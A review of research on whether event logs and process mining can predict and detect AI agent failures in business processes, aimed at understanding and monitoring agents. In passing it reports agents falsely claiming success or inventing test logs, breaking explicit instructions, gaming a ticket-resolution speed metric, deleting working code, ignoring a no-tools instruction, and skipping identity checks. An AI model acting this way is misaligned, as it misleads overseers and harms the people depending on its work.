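| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | December 2026 | 83.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | prohibitions, difficulty, department |

The percentages aren't comparable because each test has its own tasks and standard of success. The payments test has only long tasks, so it can't show whether agents fail because a case is long or because it is unusual.

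Banerjee and colleagues come closest to splitting results by type of case. Of their 555 tasks, 165 (30%) prohibit the agent from doing something, such as using a certain tool or changing a protected record. The 16 systems they tested completed 66.8% of these tasks and 82.1% of the other 390, so the failure rate was 1.9 times as high on tasks with a prohibition. About 56% of the failures were still on tasks without one. By the formula from the first section, the failure rate on tasks with a prohibition would have to be 2.4 times as high for them to account for most of the failures.

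On the restricted tasks, the agents respected the prohibition in 91.2% of runs, and nearly three quarters of their failures came from not completing the permitted part of the job. All the systems scored 5 to 27 points lower on tasks the researchers had labelled hard than on those labelled easy. These labels reflect the researchers' judgement, not how often such tasks occur.

The failures did cluster by department. Customer support had 23% of the tasks but about 44% of the failures, and every system scored lower there than overall. A company could therefore introduce the agent in other departments first, without having to identify any rare cases.

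Some failures don't depend on the case. GPT-6 Sol tried each of the 50 payments tasks three times. It succeeded in 92 of the 150 runs, but only 20 tasks succeeded all three times. The other 30 tasks account for 32 successes, with at most two each, so at least 16 of them succeeded in one run and failed in another. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 of the 555 customer tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had a different result the second time. The task and the starting records were the same both times, so no column in an event log could have predicted which attempt would fail.

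### What the tests leave out

These tests include only the exceptions their writers thought of. By the estimate given earlier, the larger invoice company's log lacked about 1,000 variants, and a test writer working from that log or from the written procedure would probably miss many of them too. Tests can also make problems too frequent. *World of Workflows* put a trap in every task, and real clerks presumably meet them less often.

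The customers are language models that follow a script. When Zhao and colleagues tried four different models as the customer, the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B varied only between 30.7% and 36.0%. But all four had the same instructions and facts. Real customers may not know their account number, may misremember what they agreed to, or may hang up. The effect of customers who correct themselves suggests that such differences matter.

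The grading also has errors. Quan and colleagues reviewed the failures that three other testing methods had reported, and confirmed a broken business rule in only 25%, 47% and 6% of them, compared with 83% for their own program. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other methods, because a reported failure isn't always a claim that the agent broke a rule. Still, a company that buys an agent based on such scores has reason to ask who checked them.

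Researchers choose the mix of tasks in a test, and their choice can reverse the finding about where most failures occur. In the customer tasks, the failure rate was 33.2% with a prohibition and 17.9% without. At those rates, requests involving a prohibition would account for about 9% of an agent's failures at a company where they made up 5% of requests, and about 74% of the same agent's failures at a company where they made up 60%. A company can get the real shares from its event log if the log records whatever makes a request restricted, such as the owner of a booking or the date of a purchase.

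## What goes wrong once agents are deployed?

Once a company deploys an agent, the company's customers and suppliers determine the mix of cases it handles. Many of the reported failures of deployed agents happened during ordinary jobs. Agents ignored explicit instructions, called tools that failed, or said they had finished when they hadn't. A company could have foreseen few of these failures from its event log. But most of the reports come from programmers, and the reports don't give a failure rate because nobody counted the jobs that went well.

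### Short stretches of work under supervision

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. It analyses 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent carries out at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation. Of these, 74% have people check the agent's output, and 52% use a language model as a judge. The paper describes these 74% as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure may only show how many use human evaluation at all.

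Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fix the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up coverage, reviews medical need, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task but can't change the sequence.

Such limits affect which failures people see. By the formula from the previous section, an agent that gets 99% of steps right makes at least one mistake in 26% of 30-step tasks. If a person checks and corrects its work after every ten steps, about 10% of the ten-step stretches contain a mistake, and the correction keeps it from affecting the next stretch. Reports on closely supervised agents will therefore contain few of the long chains of errors that appear in tests.

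Supervision also removes the obvious mistakes. If an agent makes 42 mistakes in 1,000 invoices and the reviewing clerk catches 35, the remaining seven are the ones a clerk tends to overlook. An analyst who studies only those seven will get a distorted picture of where the agent usually fails.

Some of the interviewed teams have a model score each output. They send the low-scoring outputs to experts and check a random share of the rest. If the consulting invoice from the first section scored well, a company that checked 5% of its high-scoring invoices would have a one in 20 chance of reviewing it. The insurance team often learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

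The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are now old, so these limits may have loosened since 2025. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from Reddit posts. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of user-described failures in which agents didn't follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% to 21%. The share in which agents stopped too early, wasted resources or ran on without progress grew. One possible reason, the paper suggests, is that people now delegate larger tasks.

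### Where the reports come from

Much of the evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems, called issues. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses GitHub to study harm that coding tools caused during normal use, such as deleted files. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) studies failures in a wider range of agents, using GitHub data up to August 2025. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines the code of agent systems to find out what happens when a server restarts.

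| Study | Starting point | What remained | What the researchers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 GitHub issues | 547 confirmed safety failures | setup errors, bugs without operational harm, six agent frameworks |
| Li and colleagues | about 7,000 GitHub search results | 1,196 failures in 467 issues and proposed code changes | ordinary software defects |
| Mastouri and colleagues | 225,367 GitHub repositories | 433 agent systems | projects with fewer than ten stars, and those without a container set-up |
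| Mittal and colleagues | 163,487 Reddit posts | 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts | outages, and tasks beyond the agent's ability |

The 547 failures make up 3.3% of the 16,586 issues. This percentage doesn't measure how often coding agents fail, because the issues are mostly complaints and requests rather than a sample of agents' jobs. People are also more likely to report severe failures, which may partly explain why Al Hasan and Biswas rated 60% of the failures as high or critical in severity.

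The researchers' findings depend partly on which failures they excluded. Al Hasan and Biswas left out six frameworks because the issues reported for them were mainly about tools and usage. Li and colleagues kept failures of that kind, and attribute 47% of their 1,196 cases to something outside the agent. A manager who read only the first study would probably worry mainly about the model, but reading only the second might make them worry just as much about the software around it.

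People also report some failures more readily than others. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users written scenarios for 23 types of failure and asked which they had experienced. The answers barely correlated with how often each type appeared on Reddit (0.03), or with what the same people had remembered before seeing the scenarios (−0.06). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

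The users also expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 users rated each type. They judged scenarios, so their ratings don't measure how often people notice real failures. If they are right, counts of reported failures will understate the number of serious ones.

### Unusual cases

Over 65% of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. These are everyday tasks for a coding tool, so they may not be especially risky. If they make up the same share of all the jobs people give these tools, they fail at the same rate as other jobs.

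None of the studies records whether a failure happened on a rare case. The closest category in Li and colleagues' classification is probably "generalization failure". It accounts for 17 of the 397 failures they collected from research papers, but only one of the 1,196 from GitHub. Other categories could also include rare cases, because developers reporting a bug usually describe what broke and not how often such a case comes up.

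This cause is the easiest to find in an event log, because the log shows which sequences are rare. But these reports contain little evidence that rare sequences account for most failures.

### Misread and missing rules

The most common failure in the GitHub incident study was breaking an explicit instruction, which happened in 221 of the 547 cases (40%). One developer told Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then wrongly reported that it had undone the change.

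In other cases, nobody had stated the rule. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent never checked the size of the data and chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for a set-up that should have cost about $30.

Mittal and colleagues paraphrase an anonymous account of a similar failure in customer-facing work, in which an agent gave a user real customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. An event log would probably show an ordinary enquiry, because the fault was in the content of the answer.

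A log of the clerks' work can show that they followed a rule, but not that an agent will interpret it the same way. After the agent starts work, conformance checking can find some violations, such as a payment before approval. In the database case, a rule comparing the monthly charge with a budget could have raised an alarm in the first month. But someone would have had to set that budget, and the agent might have chosen a cheaper database if it had been given the budget.

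### Faulty tools and integrations

In Li and colleagues' GitHub data, the largest category is cases where an external tool or service failed (315 of 1,196, or 26%). The second largest is cases where the agent misused a tool (178, or 15%). Only eight cases were planning failures, which research papers discuss much more.

The two largest categories can look identical to a user. Suppose an invoice agent asks the purchasing system for an order and gets an error. The purchasing system may be down, or the agent may have sent an order number that doesn't exist. A better model might help with the second problem but wouldn't fix the first. Of the 50 cases that Li and colleagues examined more closely, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of these were external faults, and developers made all ten fixes outside the agent. The other seven were agent faults, and developers made four of those fixes in the agent itself.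 These numbers are small, but they suggest it is worth finding out which kind of fault occurred before replacing the model.

(Some integration faults appear before launch. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, collected 1,268 bugs that people met while building agents. One of their categories is for programs that can't read the format of the model's output.)

An outage of the purchasing system affects whichever invoices arrive that morning, routine or rare, so the failures cluster in time and not by variant. The clerks' log may show earlier outages as mornings when nobody matched any invoices. An analyst could use these gaps to estimate how often the system goes down. A clerk would probably wait an hour and try again, but an analyst can't learn from the log what an agent will do.

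### Restarts, old notes and new models

Companies often run software in *containers*, packages that a hosting platform can stop or replace at any time, for example to install an update. Replacing a container destroys anything stored only inside it. This is a problem for agents that have to remember a conversation or wait for a person's approval.

Mastouri and colleagues examined 433 open-source systems built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for agents. The paper calls them "deployed" because they include the files for running the agent in a container, but businesses may not be using them. Of the 265 systems that need to keep information between requests, 37% lose it when they restart and 42% lose it when the platform replaces the container. Of the 56 systems that pause for a person's input and could be assessed, 23 (41%) lose the paused task when they restart.

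These figures come from reading code, but the researchers also ran 12 of the systems and triggered restarts, replacements and similar events. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. They also found 122 repairs that developers had made for problems of this kind, in 63 projects.

Suppose an agent matches an invoice and then waits for a manager's approval. If a restart deletes the paused task, the event log shows only ⟨R, M⟩, just as it would if the manager were on holiday. An analyst could find such invoices by looking for stalled cases, but would need the platform's own records to identify the cause.

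Restarts can also make unusual cases look hard for an agent. If the platform restarts once a week, an invoice that waits four hours for approval has about a 2% chance of being interrupted by a restart, while one that waits three days has a 43% chance. Disputed invoices tend to wait longer, so an analyst might conclude that the agent can't handle disputes, even though the restarts had nothing to do with the invoices' content. The agent would do much better if it saved its paused tasks outside the container.

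A restart can also make an agent repeat an action. This happened in one of the tested systems after an interruption, when resending the request triggered the same action again. If that action were a payment, the trace would be ⟨R, M, A, P, P⟩, and a rule allowing only one payment per invoice would catch the duplicate.

Other changes leave the agent running but make its information wrong. In one GitHub incident, a coding agent relied on eight-day-old notes, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding it. The consulting invoice failed similarly, because the agent followed a procedure from before the limit changed. Pan and colleagues report that model upgrades can also break agents that developers had tuned to an earlier model, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one.

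### False reports of success

Al Hasan and Biswas use three labels for misleading reports. They found 86 incidents in which an agent claimed without evidence to have done something, 53 in which it also produced false evidence, such as an invented test log, and 50 in which it presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound. An incident can have several labels, so the three labels cover at most 189 incidents, or 35%. They describe what the agent wrote, not what it intended. In 10% of all the failures on Reddit, the agent reported actions it never took.

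In one of the anonymous accounts that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, a company measured its customer support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. The account doesn't name the company and hasn't been independently confirmed, but the risk is plausible for any company that rewards speed.

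That company's event log would show the same steps as before in less time, so the change would at first look like an improvement. If the log records customers' confirmations, an analyst can use a precedence rule to find every ticket that the agent closed too early. Otherwise the analyst would have to wait for customers to reopen their tickets, and some may give up instead.

The problem is worse if the agent writes its own log entries. An invoice agent that records M without comparing anything produces the trace ⟨R, M, A, P⟩, which conforms perfectly. To detect this, a company needs a record from another system, such as the purchasing system's list of orders the agent opened.

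### What an event log could have shown

Here is what a business could reasonably expect to learn from its log about each cause:

| Cause | From the clerks' log, before launch | From the log after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual case | which sequences are rare, if they have already occurred | the rare sequence |
| Misread or missing rule | how clerks applied the rule | violations that involve recorded steps, amounts or people |
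| Faulty tool or integration | past outages that also stopped the clerks | many late or missing steps at the same time |
| Change in the environment | earlier changes to the process, but not restarts of the agent | stalled cases and repeated steps |
| False report of success | nothing | a mismatch with another system's records |

The log is more useful after a failure than before launch, but even then it usually shows a symptom, such as a missing step, that several causes could have produced. One incident can also have more than one cause. The agent that changed the configuration file broke a rule and falsely reported that it had undone the change. It had also added a software library without checking that the hosting platform supported it, which caused a separate crash.

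### Too many programmers

All 547 incidents in the GitHub study involve coding tools. Three Reddit communities about coding assistants supplied 74% of the posts that described a failure (3,220 of 4,367). Pan and colleagues' survey covers more of the business world. Of the 69 agents with a stated field, 44% were used in finance and banking, though an agent could belong to several fields. But the survey was about how teams build and check agents, and it didn't count failures.

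Coding agents can often edit files and run commands, so they have many opportunities to destroy things. Al Hasan and Biswas found 134 destructive operations. In one session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. An invoice agent that can only look up orders and send messages can't do that kind of damage, so business agents would probably destroy data less often than the incident reports suggest.

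They may well understate mistakes that are harder to notice. A programmer can often run tests and learn within minutes that something is broken, but Pan and colleagues found that most agents outside coding have no such quick, automatic check. If an invoice agent overpays a supplier, the company may not find out until the supplier mentions it.

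## Can an agent's own traces show where it fails?

An agent's trace contains much that the event log leaves out, such as the documents the agent opened, the values it passed to each tool and what it told the customer. Researchers have used traces to find skipped checks, agents doing each other's work and unsupported answers, often in runs that a test had scored as perfect. Their methods are much weaker when an agent takes all the right steps but gets a fact wrong. They are also largely untried in business, as all the experiments below used benchmarks, toy systems or research prototypes.

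### Turning a trace into an event log

To mine agent traces, an analyst has to decide what counts as a case, what counts as an activity and which invoice or ticket each record concerns. Suppose an agent at the small invoice company handles an invoice with a wrong price in two sessions (the records are invented):

| Session | Record in the agent trace | Activity | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: find order 4417 (error, no such order) | Look up order | 102 |
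| 1 | Tool call: find order 4471 (found) | Look up order | 102 |
| 1 | Model call: compare the prices | none | 102 |
| 1 | Tool call: send a message to the supplier | Query supplier | 102 |
| 2 | Tool call: read the inbox (three replies) | Read replies | 102, 105, 109 |
| 2 | Tool call: find order 4471 (found) | Look up order | 102 |

The company's ordinary event log would reduce all this to ⟨R, M, Q, M⟩.

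*COMPASS* (Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth), a method for improving agents through process mining, treats one run of the agent as a case. If each session is a case, and an agent forgets its first query and sends it again in session 2, each case would show one query and nobody would notice the duplicate. With one case per invoice, the duplicate is visible, but the inbox record belongs to three cases. An object-centric log would avoid copying that record into each case.

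Choosing activity names involves a similar trade-off. Tool names recur from case to case, which process mining needs, but they don't show the wrong order number in the first row. Adding the result of each call ("found" or "error") to the name shows the failed attempt, but adding the order number would make almost every case unique. If the analyst drops model calls because they aren't business steps, the log will omit the price comparison, where the agent is most likely to misjudge something.

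Linking records to invoices is hard because the tool calls above contain an order number but no invoice number, and the model call may contain neither. The agent's software could attach the invoice number to every record when a task starts, although that wouldn't solve the problem for the inbox record. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that logging methods cover individual model and tool calls well but often lose the connections between agents or between systems. They also warn that traces in the same format can still mean different things. For example, two systems may both have a tool called "update invoice", but only one of the tools may also notify the supplier.

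A plain sequence also omits which component made each call. Many monitoring tools record operations as *spans*, each of which can include a link to the operation that started it. Anderson and Reza (2026), in *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, used these links to check 100,000 requests to a sample web service with no AI in it. One rule was that the service's front end must never query the database directly, which can't be checked from a log that records only "database query" and not which component made the query.

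Finally, the analyst needs to know which runs failed. Dorsch and colleagues asked their agent 69 questions about a database of semiconductor suppliers, ten times each, and split the runs by whether the agent judged that it had succeeded. A run in which the agent was confidently wrong was therefore counted as a success.

### One sum, 290 times

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) tested process mining at IBM Research on a toy calculator with three agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. One agent broke an expression into steps, one did the arithmetic using tools for operations such as addition and subtraction, and a manager assigned the work. The manager had instructions to delegate and not to use tools itself.

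The researchers ran the calculator 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. They built an event log with one case per run and one row per tool call. Each activity name combined the agent and the tool, as in "Manager: addition". They derived two graphs from the log, one showing which calls followed each other and how often, and the other showing the estimated dependencies between calls.

In most runs, the manager used the arithmetic tools directly. If each activity had been labeled with only the tool's name, "addition" would have looked the same whichever agent did it. The graphs also showed the calculator agent using a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the input had none. The logs showed that the model sometimes added parentheses around parts of the expression.

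The researchers also wanted to know which differences between runs the developer had intended. For instance, either the calculator agent or the manager did the addition after the division. The researchers gave this rule to a language model and asked it to find a matching instruction in the program. The model found the sentence that sets the order of operations, which explains why addition follows division but not why the manager would do the addition.

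They first tried giving the manager an empty list of tools, but it still called some. They then rewrote the task and the manager's description in stricter terms, and after that only the calculator agent used tools.

Even 290 runs were too few to answer some questions reliably. Only 122 of them reached the choice between the two agents after division. A path that 1% of runs take at that point has a 29% chance of not appearing in 122 runs. Fournier and colleagues use the earlier rare-path rule to calculate that they would need 418 more runs to be 95% sure of seeing it.

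The finding about the manager would matter in a business because many companies require one person to approve an invoice and another to pay it. If one agent did both, the trace ⟨R, M, A, P⟩ would look normal unless the log recorded who did each step.

Other parts of the study apply less well to business processes. The input never changed, so every difference between runs came from the system. Real invoices differ, so an analyst would have to work out whether an unusual path came from the agent or from the invoice. A company could avoid this by running one invoice hundreds of times in a test copy of its software. The method also doesn't check the numbers. A run that subtracted 24 from 3 would follow the same path as one that correctly subtracted 2.4 and got 0.6. Fournier and colleagues call for tests on real applications.

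### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

A graph shows what an agent usually does, which may be wrong, as with the manager. Checking a trace against rules requires someone to write the rules. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a program that takes them from the agent's own instructions. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the explicit rules in the instructions and tool descriptions. For an airline agent it found 68 rules about what to say and 36 about the order of steps.
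2. It reads the customer's request and predicts which tool calls the agent should make.
3. Further model calls compare the trace with these rules and predictions, and score it out of 100.

AgentPex evaluated 424 traces from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. In one trace, a customer with seven flight bookings asks the agent to cancel two duplicates. The agent cancels the right ones, so the benchmark gives it full marks, but AgentPex scores it 85, partly because the agent never checks that the cancellations went through.

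Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%) of 58 runs with a perfect outcome. That figure overstates the problem, because 449 of the 723 violations counted for this model broke a technical rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message.

Some of the rarer violations are more serious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped a check after a change 30 times, and did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator 11 times. OpenAI's o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity seven times, which the other two models never did. Its outcome score was close to theirs, so a company that looked only at outcomes would have had no reason to keep it away from customer accounts. All three models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

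The evidence on false alarms is thin. The researchers checked 13 reported violations by hand, all from telecom, and found that all 13 had happened. With so few checks, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. The researchers did not check whether the violations mattered.

AgentPex is poor at detecting wrong results. With a cutoff of 65 on its score for what the agent said, it flagged only 48% of the runs that failed the benchmark. Sharma and colleagues explain that a wrong database entry often doesn't show up in the conversation. AgentPex does check whether the values in a tool call come from the conversation, which could expose an invented invoice number. This check would help less if the customer had mentioned two numbers and the agent picked the wrong one.

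Checking one trace cost about two cents, so the larger invoice company could check its 10,000 invoices a year for roughly $190. But if AgentPex flagged 83% of the good traces, staff wouldn't have time to read the alerts. Sharma and colleagues expect such alert fatigue and suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates.

### Rules in temporal logic

AgentPex relies on a language model's judgement, which can vary. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in temporal logic instead, so that a program gives the same verdict every time. Temporal logic, the basis of the Declare rules described earlier, adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("at some later point") to ordinary logic. Here is one of their rules:

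G(search → F cite)

It requires the agent to cite something after every search. An invoice company could similarly require its agent to open the purchase order before recording a match. That rule would catch an agent that records a match without comparing anything, as long as the trace is written by the agent's software and not by the agent itself.

The rules can refer to values as well as steps, as many business rules must. In an example from *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating tests of such rules, someone requests a monitor that is already in stock. A trace violates the rule if the agent creates a purchase order for the monitor, though the same call would presumably be right if the monitor were out of stock.

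Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks that require 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools have names like "tool_a" and do simple arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of steps. A score based on final answers would not have shown these ordering failures. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 out of 1 for following the procedure but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs.

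A formal rule can still raise false alarms if it is too strict. The researchers derived the rules for each task from a single reference run, so an agent that did two independent steps in a different order may have broken them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results suggest that many of its departures from the rules did not harm its answers. In a deployed system, experts would have to write the rules, and the study doesn't test how well they would do it.

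In a second experiment, the researchers asked three models where to find particular functions in 16 public software projects. An answer passed only if every name, file path and number in it appeared in something a tool had returned. With the standard instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers passed. It had apparently memorised the code in training. An invoice agent that worked this way might quote a supplier's usual payment terms without opening the contract, and it would be wrong if the terms had changed.

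This check often disagreed with a language model that judged the same answers. The published percentages imply that out of every 1,000 answers, the judge accepted 64 and the check accepted 209, but both accepted only about 25. The check therefore rejected most of the answers the judge accepted. It also accepted many that the judge rejected, partly because an agent that refuses to answer names nothing and so breaks no rule. The judge may be wrong too, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate.

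### Warnings before the run ends

Most of this analysis happens after the agent has finished. Of the 90 studies that Wang and colleagues review, 16 are about recording traces, 27 about structuring them (including AgentPex and the IBM study) and 47 about mining them. By their classification, only nine of the 47 mining methods can produce a result while the agent is still working, and none of those nine diagnoses the cause of a failure.

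*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that estimates the risk of failure after every step. The program turns each step into a short record of the action, tool, inputs and result, and counts the words in that record. A small neural network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 types learned from past runs. A second network with a memory of earlier steps then updates the risk estimate.

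PrefixGuard learns from past runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the step that went wrong. The user chooses the window, which is how many steps ahead it predicts failure. With a window of three steps, it learns to recognise the last few steps before a failure, while with an unlimited window it treats every step of a failed run as a sign of failure. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it.

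In one example, an agent tried to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It kept repeating repairs but never moved the phone off the old 2G network. PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 13, and the run failed at step 20.

The researchers compared PrefixGuard with four older methods. One, PPM-LSTM, comes from process mining and predicts how a case will end from the tool names and whether each call succeeded. DeepLog and LogBERT learn what normal sequences look like and flag surprising ones, and PCA flags unusual counts of activities. These are the results for customer service (τ²-bench):

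| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Share of the run left at first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard, unlimited window | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| PrefixGuard, three steps | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| PPM-LSTM, unlimited window | 75% | 10% | 16% |
| PPM-LSTM, three steps | 89% | 9% | 6% |
| PCA | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepLog | 56% | 12% | 8% |
| LogBERT | 11% | 10% | 8% |

The last column averages over failed runs and counts a missed failure as zero. PCA flagged every failure, but only about one step before the end of a typical run. PrefixGuard with an unlimited window gave eight or nine steps of warning, which might leave time for a clerk to step in.

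PrefixGuard's advantage in customer service seems to come from the content of the steps rather than their order, although order did help in web browsing tasks. The researchers also trained a simple model that averages the words in all the steps so far and ignores their order. With an unlimited window, it scored 0.856 on a measure of how well a method ranks risky moments above safe ones. PrefixGuard scored 0.855, and PPM-LSTM, which sees only tool names and results, scored 0.720. A company that keeps only activity names and times would therefore lose much of the information that made these warnings possible.

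The false alarms would be a bigger problem at a company whose agent rarely fails. About a third of the runs in this benchmark failed, so roughly four in five alarms were correct. Suppose an invoice agent gets 42 of 1,000 invoices wrong, as in the earlier example. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, PrefixGuard would flag about 37 of the 42, but also about 103 of the 958 correct invoices, so about one alarm in four would be correct.

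There are two further reasons to expect worse results in a company. First, every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so PrefixGuard may partly have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. Huang and colleagues say that its performance on new tasks and new agents has not been measured. Second, every run in the benchmark is labeled as a success or a failure. A company often has no such labels, and if it counts undetected mistakes as successes, PrefixGuard will learn to treat those mistakes as safe.

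PrefixGuard can also summarise its learned step types as a small graph and check that graph against written rules. The researchers did this for 359 retail runs, using five rules. One rule allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card that the customer owns. They found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. In five of these, the software had also accepted every action, so neither it nor the benchmark had flagged a problem. The graph merges similar histories and can therefore contain paths that no agent took, so the researchers confirmed each violation in the original trace.

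*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also builds small graphs showing which steps directly follow which, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. Building a graph takes milliseconds.

### Wrong content in a normal sequence

*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses process mining to find the steps that recur across runs, then compares what the agent wrote at the same step in successful and failed runs. It can therefore find differences between runs that follow the same sequence of steps. A language model breaks the text into features, such as the conditions the agent mentions. A decision tree then picks out the features that best separate success from failure, and another model turns them into new instructions for the agent.

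On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web searches, the new instructions raised an agent's accuracy from 70% to between 75% and 79%. This improvement doesn't prove that the program correctly identified why the agent had failed. At first, the program added instructions only when the decision tree reliably distinguished failed runs from successful ones. Dropping this requirement raised scores by an average of 5.9 points across four benchmarks, so even instructions from unreliable trees apparently helped.

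The comparison can't find mistakes that the agent makes in every run, so David and colleagues add a separate check for them. The program also can't handle numerical values such as thresholds, which is a serious gap for invoices because approval limits, tolerances and budgets are all numbers.

All of these methods could miss a mistake like the one with the consulting invoice in the first section, where the agent followed a procedure with an outdated limit.

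- AgentPex would take its rules from the same outdated procedure and find nothing wrong.
- The rule that every fact must come from a tool would be satisfied, because the agent had looked everything up.
- PrefixGuard would have learned from similar invoices that the company had recorded as successes.
- Semantic Feature Analysis would have no failed runs to compare with until the audit, and couldn't represent the limit even then.

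Yet the trace contained the evidence, in the vendor record's field about procurement review. Once the audit had found the first mistake, an analyst could have written a rule to check that field in every stored trace and find other invoices with the same problem. The event log couldn't support that search because it records this step only as M.

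## Can logs of past work predict where an agent will fail?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether logs of past work predict where an agent will fail, so the evidence on both sides comes from research on related questions. A direct test would take a log from before an agent's launch, measure how rare each case's variant is or how far the case deviates from the process model, and compare that with the agent's later failure rate.

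### The closest evidence

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from the delivery company SF Express. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, describe a program that decides appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. They give its accuracy on 993 past cases by kind of dispute, which is enough to calculate where the errors fell:

| Kind of dispute | Share of cases | Error rate | Share of all errors |
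|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 86.2% | 19.7% | 84% |
| Timeliness | 9.8% | 21.6% | 10% |
| Claims | 2.0% | 40.0% | 4% |
| Insufficient cushioning | 1.6% | 25.0% | 2% |

The program had its highest error rates on the two rarest kinds of dispute, but they produced only about 6% of its errors. If a manager sent all of those disputes to a person, more than 90% of the errors would remain.

Even the higher error rates are uncertain. The program got eight of only about 20 claims wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 19% to 64%. The program is also a set of fixed rules, 1,193 lines long, that never calls a language model, so it isn't an agent. A kind of dispute is also a much broader category than a variant.

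Zha and colleagues also gave their rules to language models as written instructions. About 35% of the remaining errors involved rare combinations of paths through the rules, which fits the common view better. How much better depends on the share of cases that involve such combinations. If that share is 10%, the models failed on those cases almost five times as often as on the rest, but if it is 35%, they failed equally often on both.

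The closest result on deviation concerns agents' own traces. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that when an agent leaves the usual successful path, its next step is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too, which the paper calls a gradual drift. This could help a company monitor a running agent, but there are no agent traces before launch.

### Some cases are predictably hard

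Some tasks are reliably harder for agents than others, and software can identify many of them beforehand. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a predictor that rates coding tasks without seeing the agent work. When it compares two tasks it hasn't seen before, one that the agent failed and one that it completed, it rates the failed task as riskier 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that reads only the problem statement is right 79% of the time.

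In their own experiments, however, it was hard to predict which attempt at a task would fail. Programs that watched the early steps of a run did barely better than chance (50 to 55%). A predictor can score well overall without this ability. In one example, an agent tried two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other only once. A predictor that knows just those two success rates scores 90% at ranking successful runs above failed ones across all 20, yet it can't tell which attempt at either task will fail. A company could therefore hope to learn which kinds of invoice to keep away from its agent, but not which attempt at a particular invoice will go wrong.

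Business software shows a similar pattern. *Anchor* (2026) generates tasks for the kind of system that companies use for purchasing and sales, and labels them easy, medium or hard based on the generator's settings. Given five attempts at each task, coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks at least once, compared with 22.3% of the hard ones.

These predictions all relied on the content of the task, and none used an event log. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), for example, works from descriptions of 5,230 tasks, the software they take place in and the actions available to the agent. A log with only case numbers, activities and times contains almost none of this information. A log that also records amounts, suppliers and product types contains more. Even a basic log shows which cases tend to be long, and longer cases give an agent more chances to make a mistake.

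If an agent was built from a log, the log might also predict where the agent will fail. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (Bala, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) derives agents from the history of an open-source software project. It drops activities and transitions that fall below about 2% of the events for each role. For a role with 10,000 events, this removes anything that happened fewer than about 200 times. An agent built this way would probably struggle with the dropped steps, which the company could list in advance. The paper's evaluation consisted of functional tests and a study in which ten people judged the agents' specifications, so this is still a prediction.

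### What the vendors say

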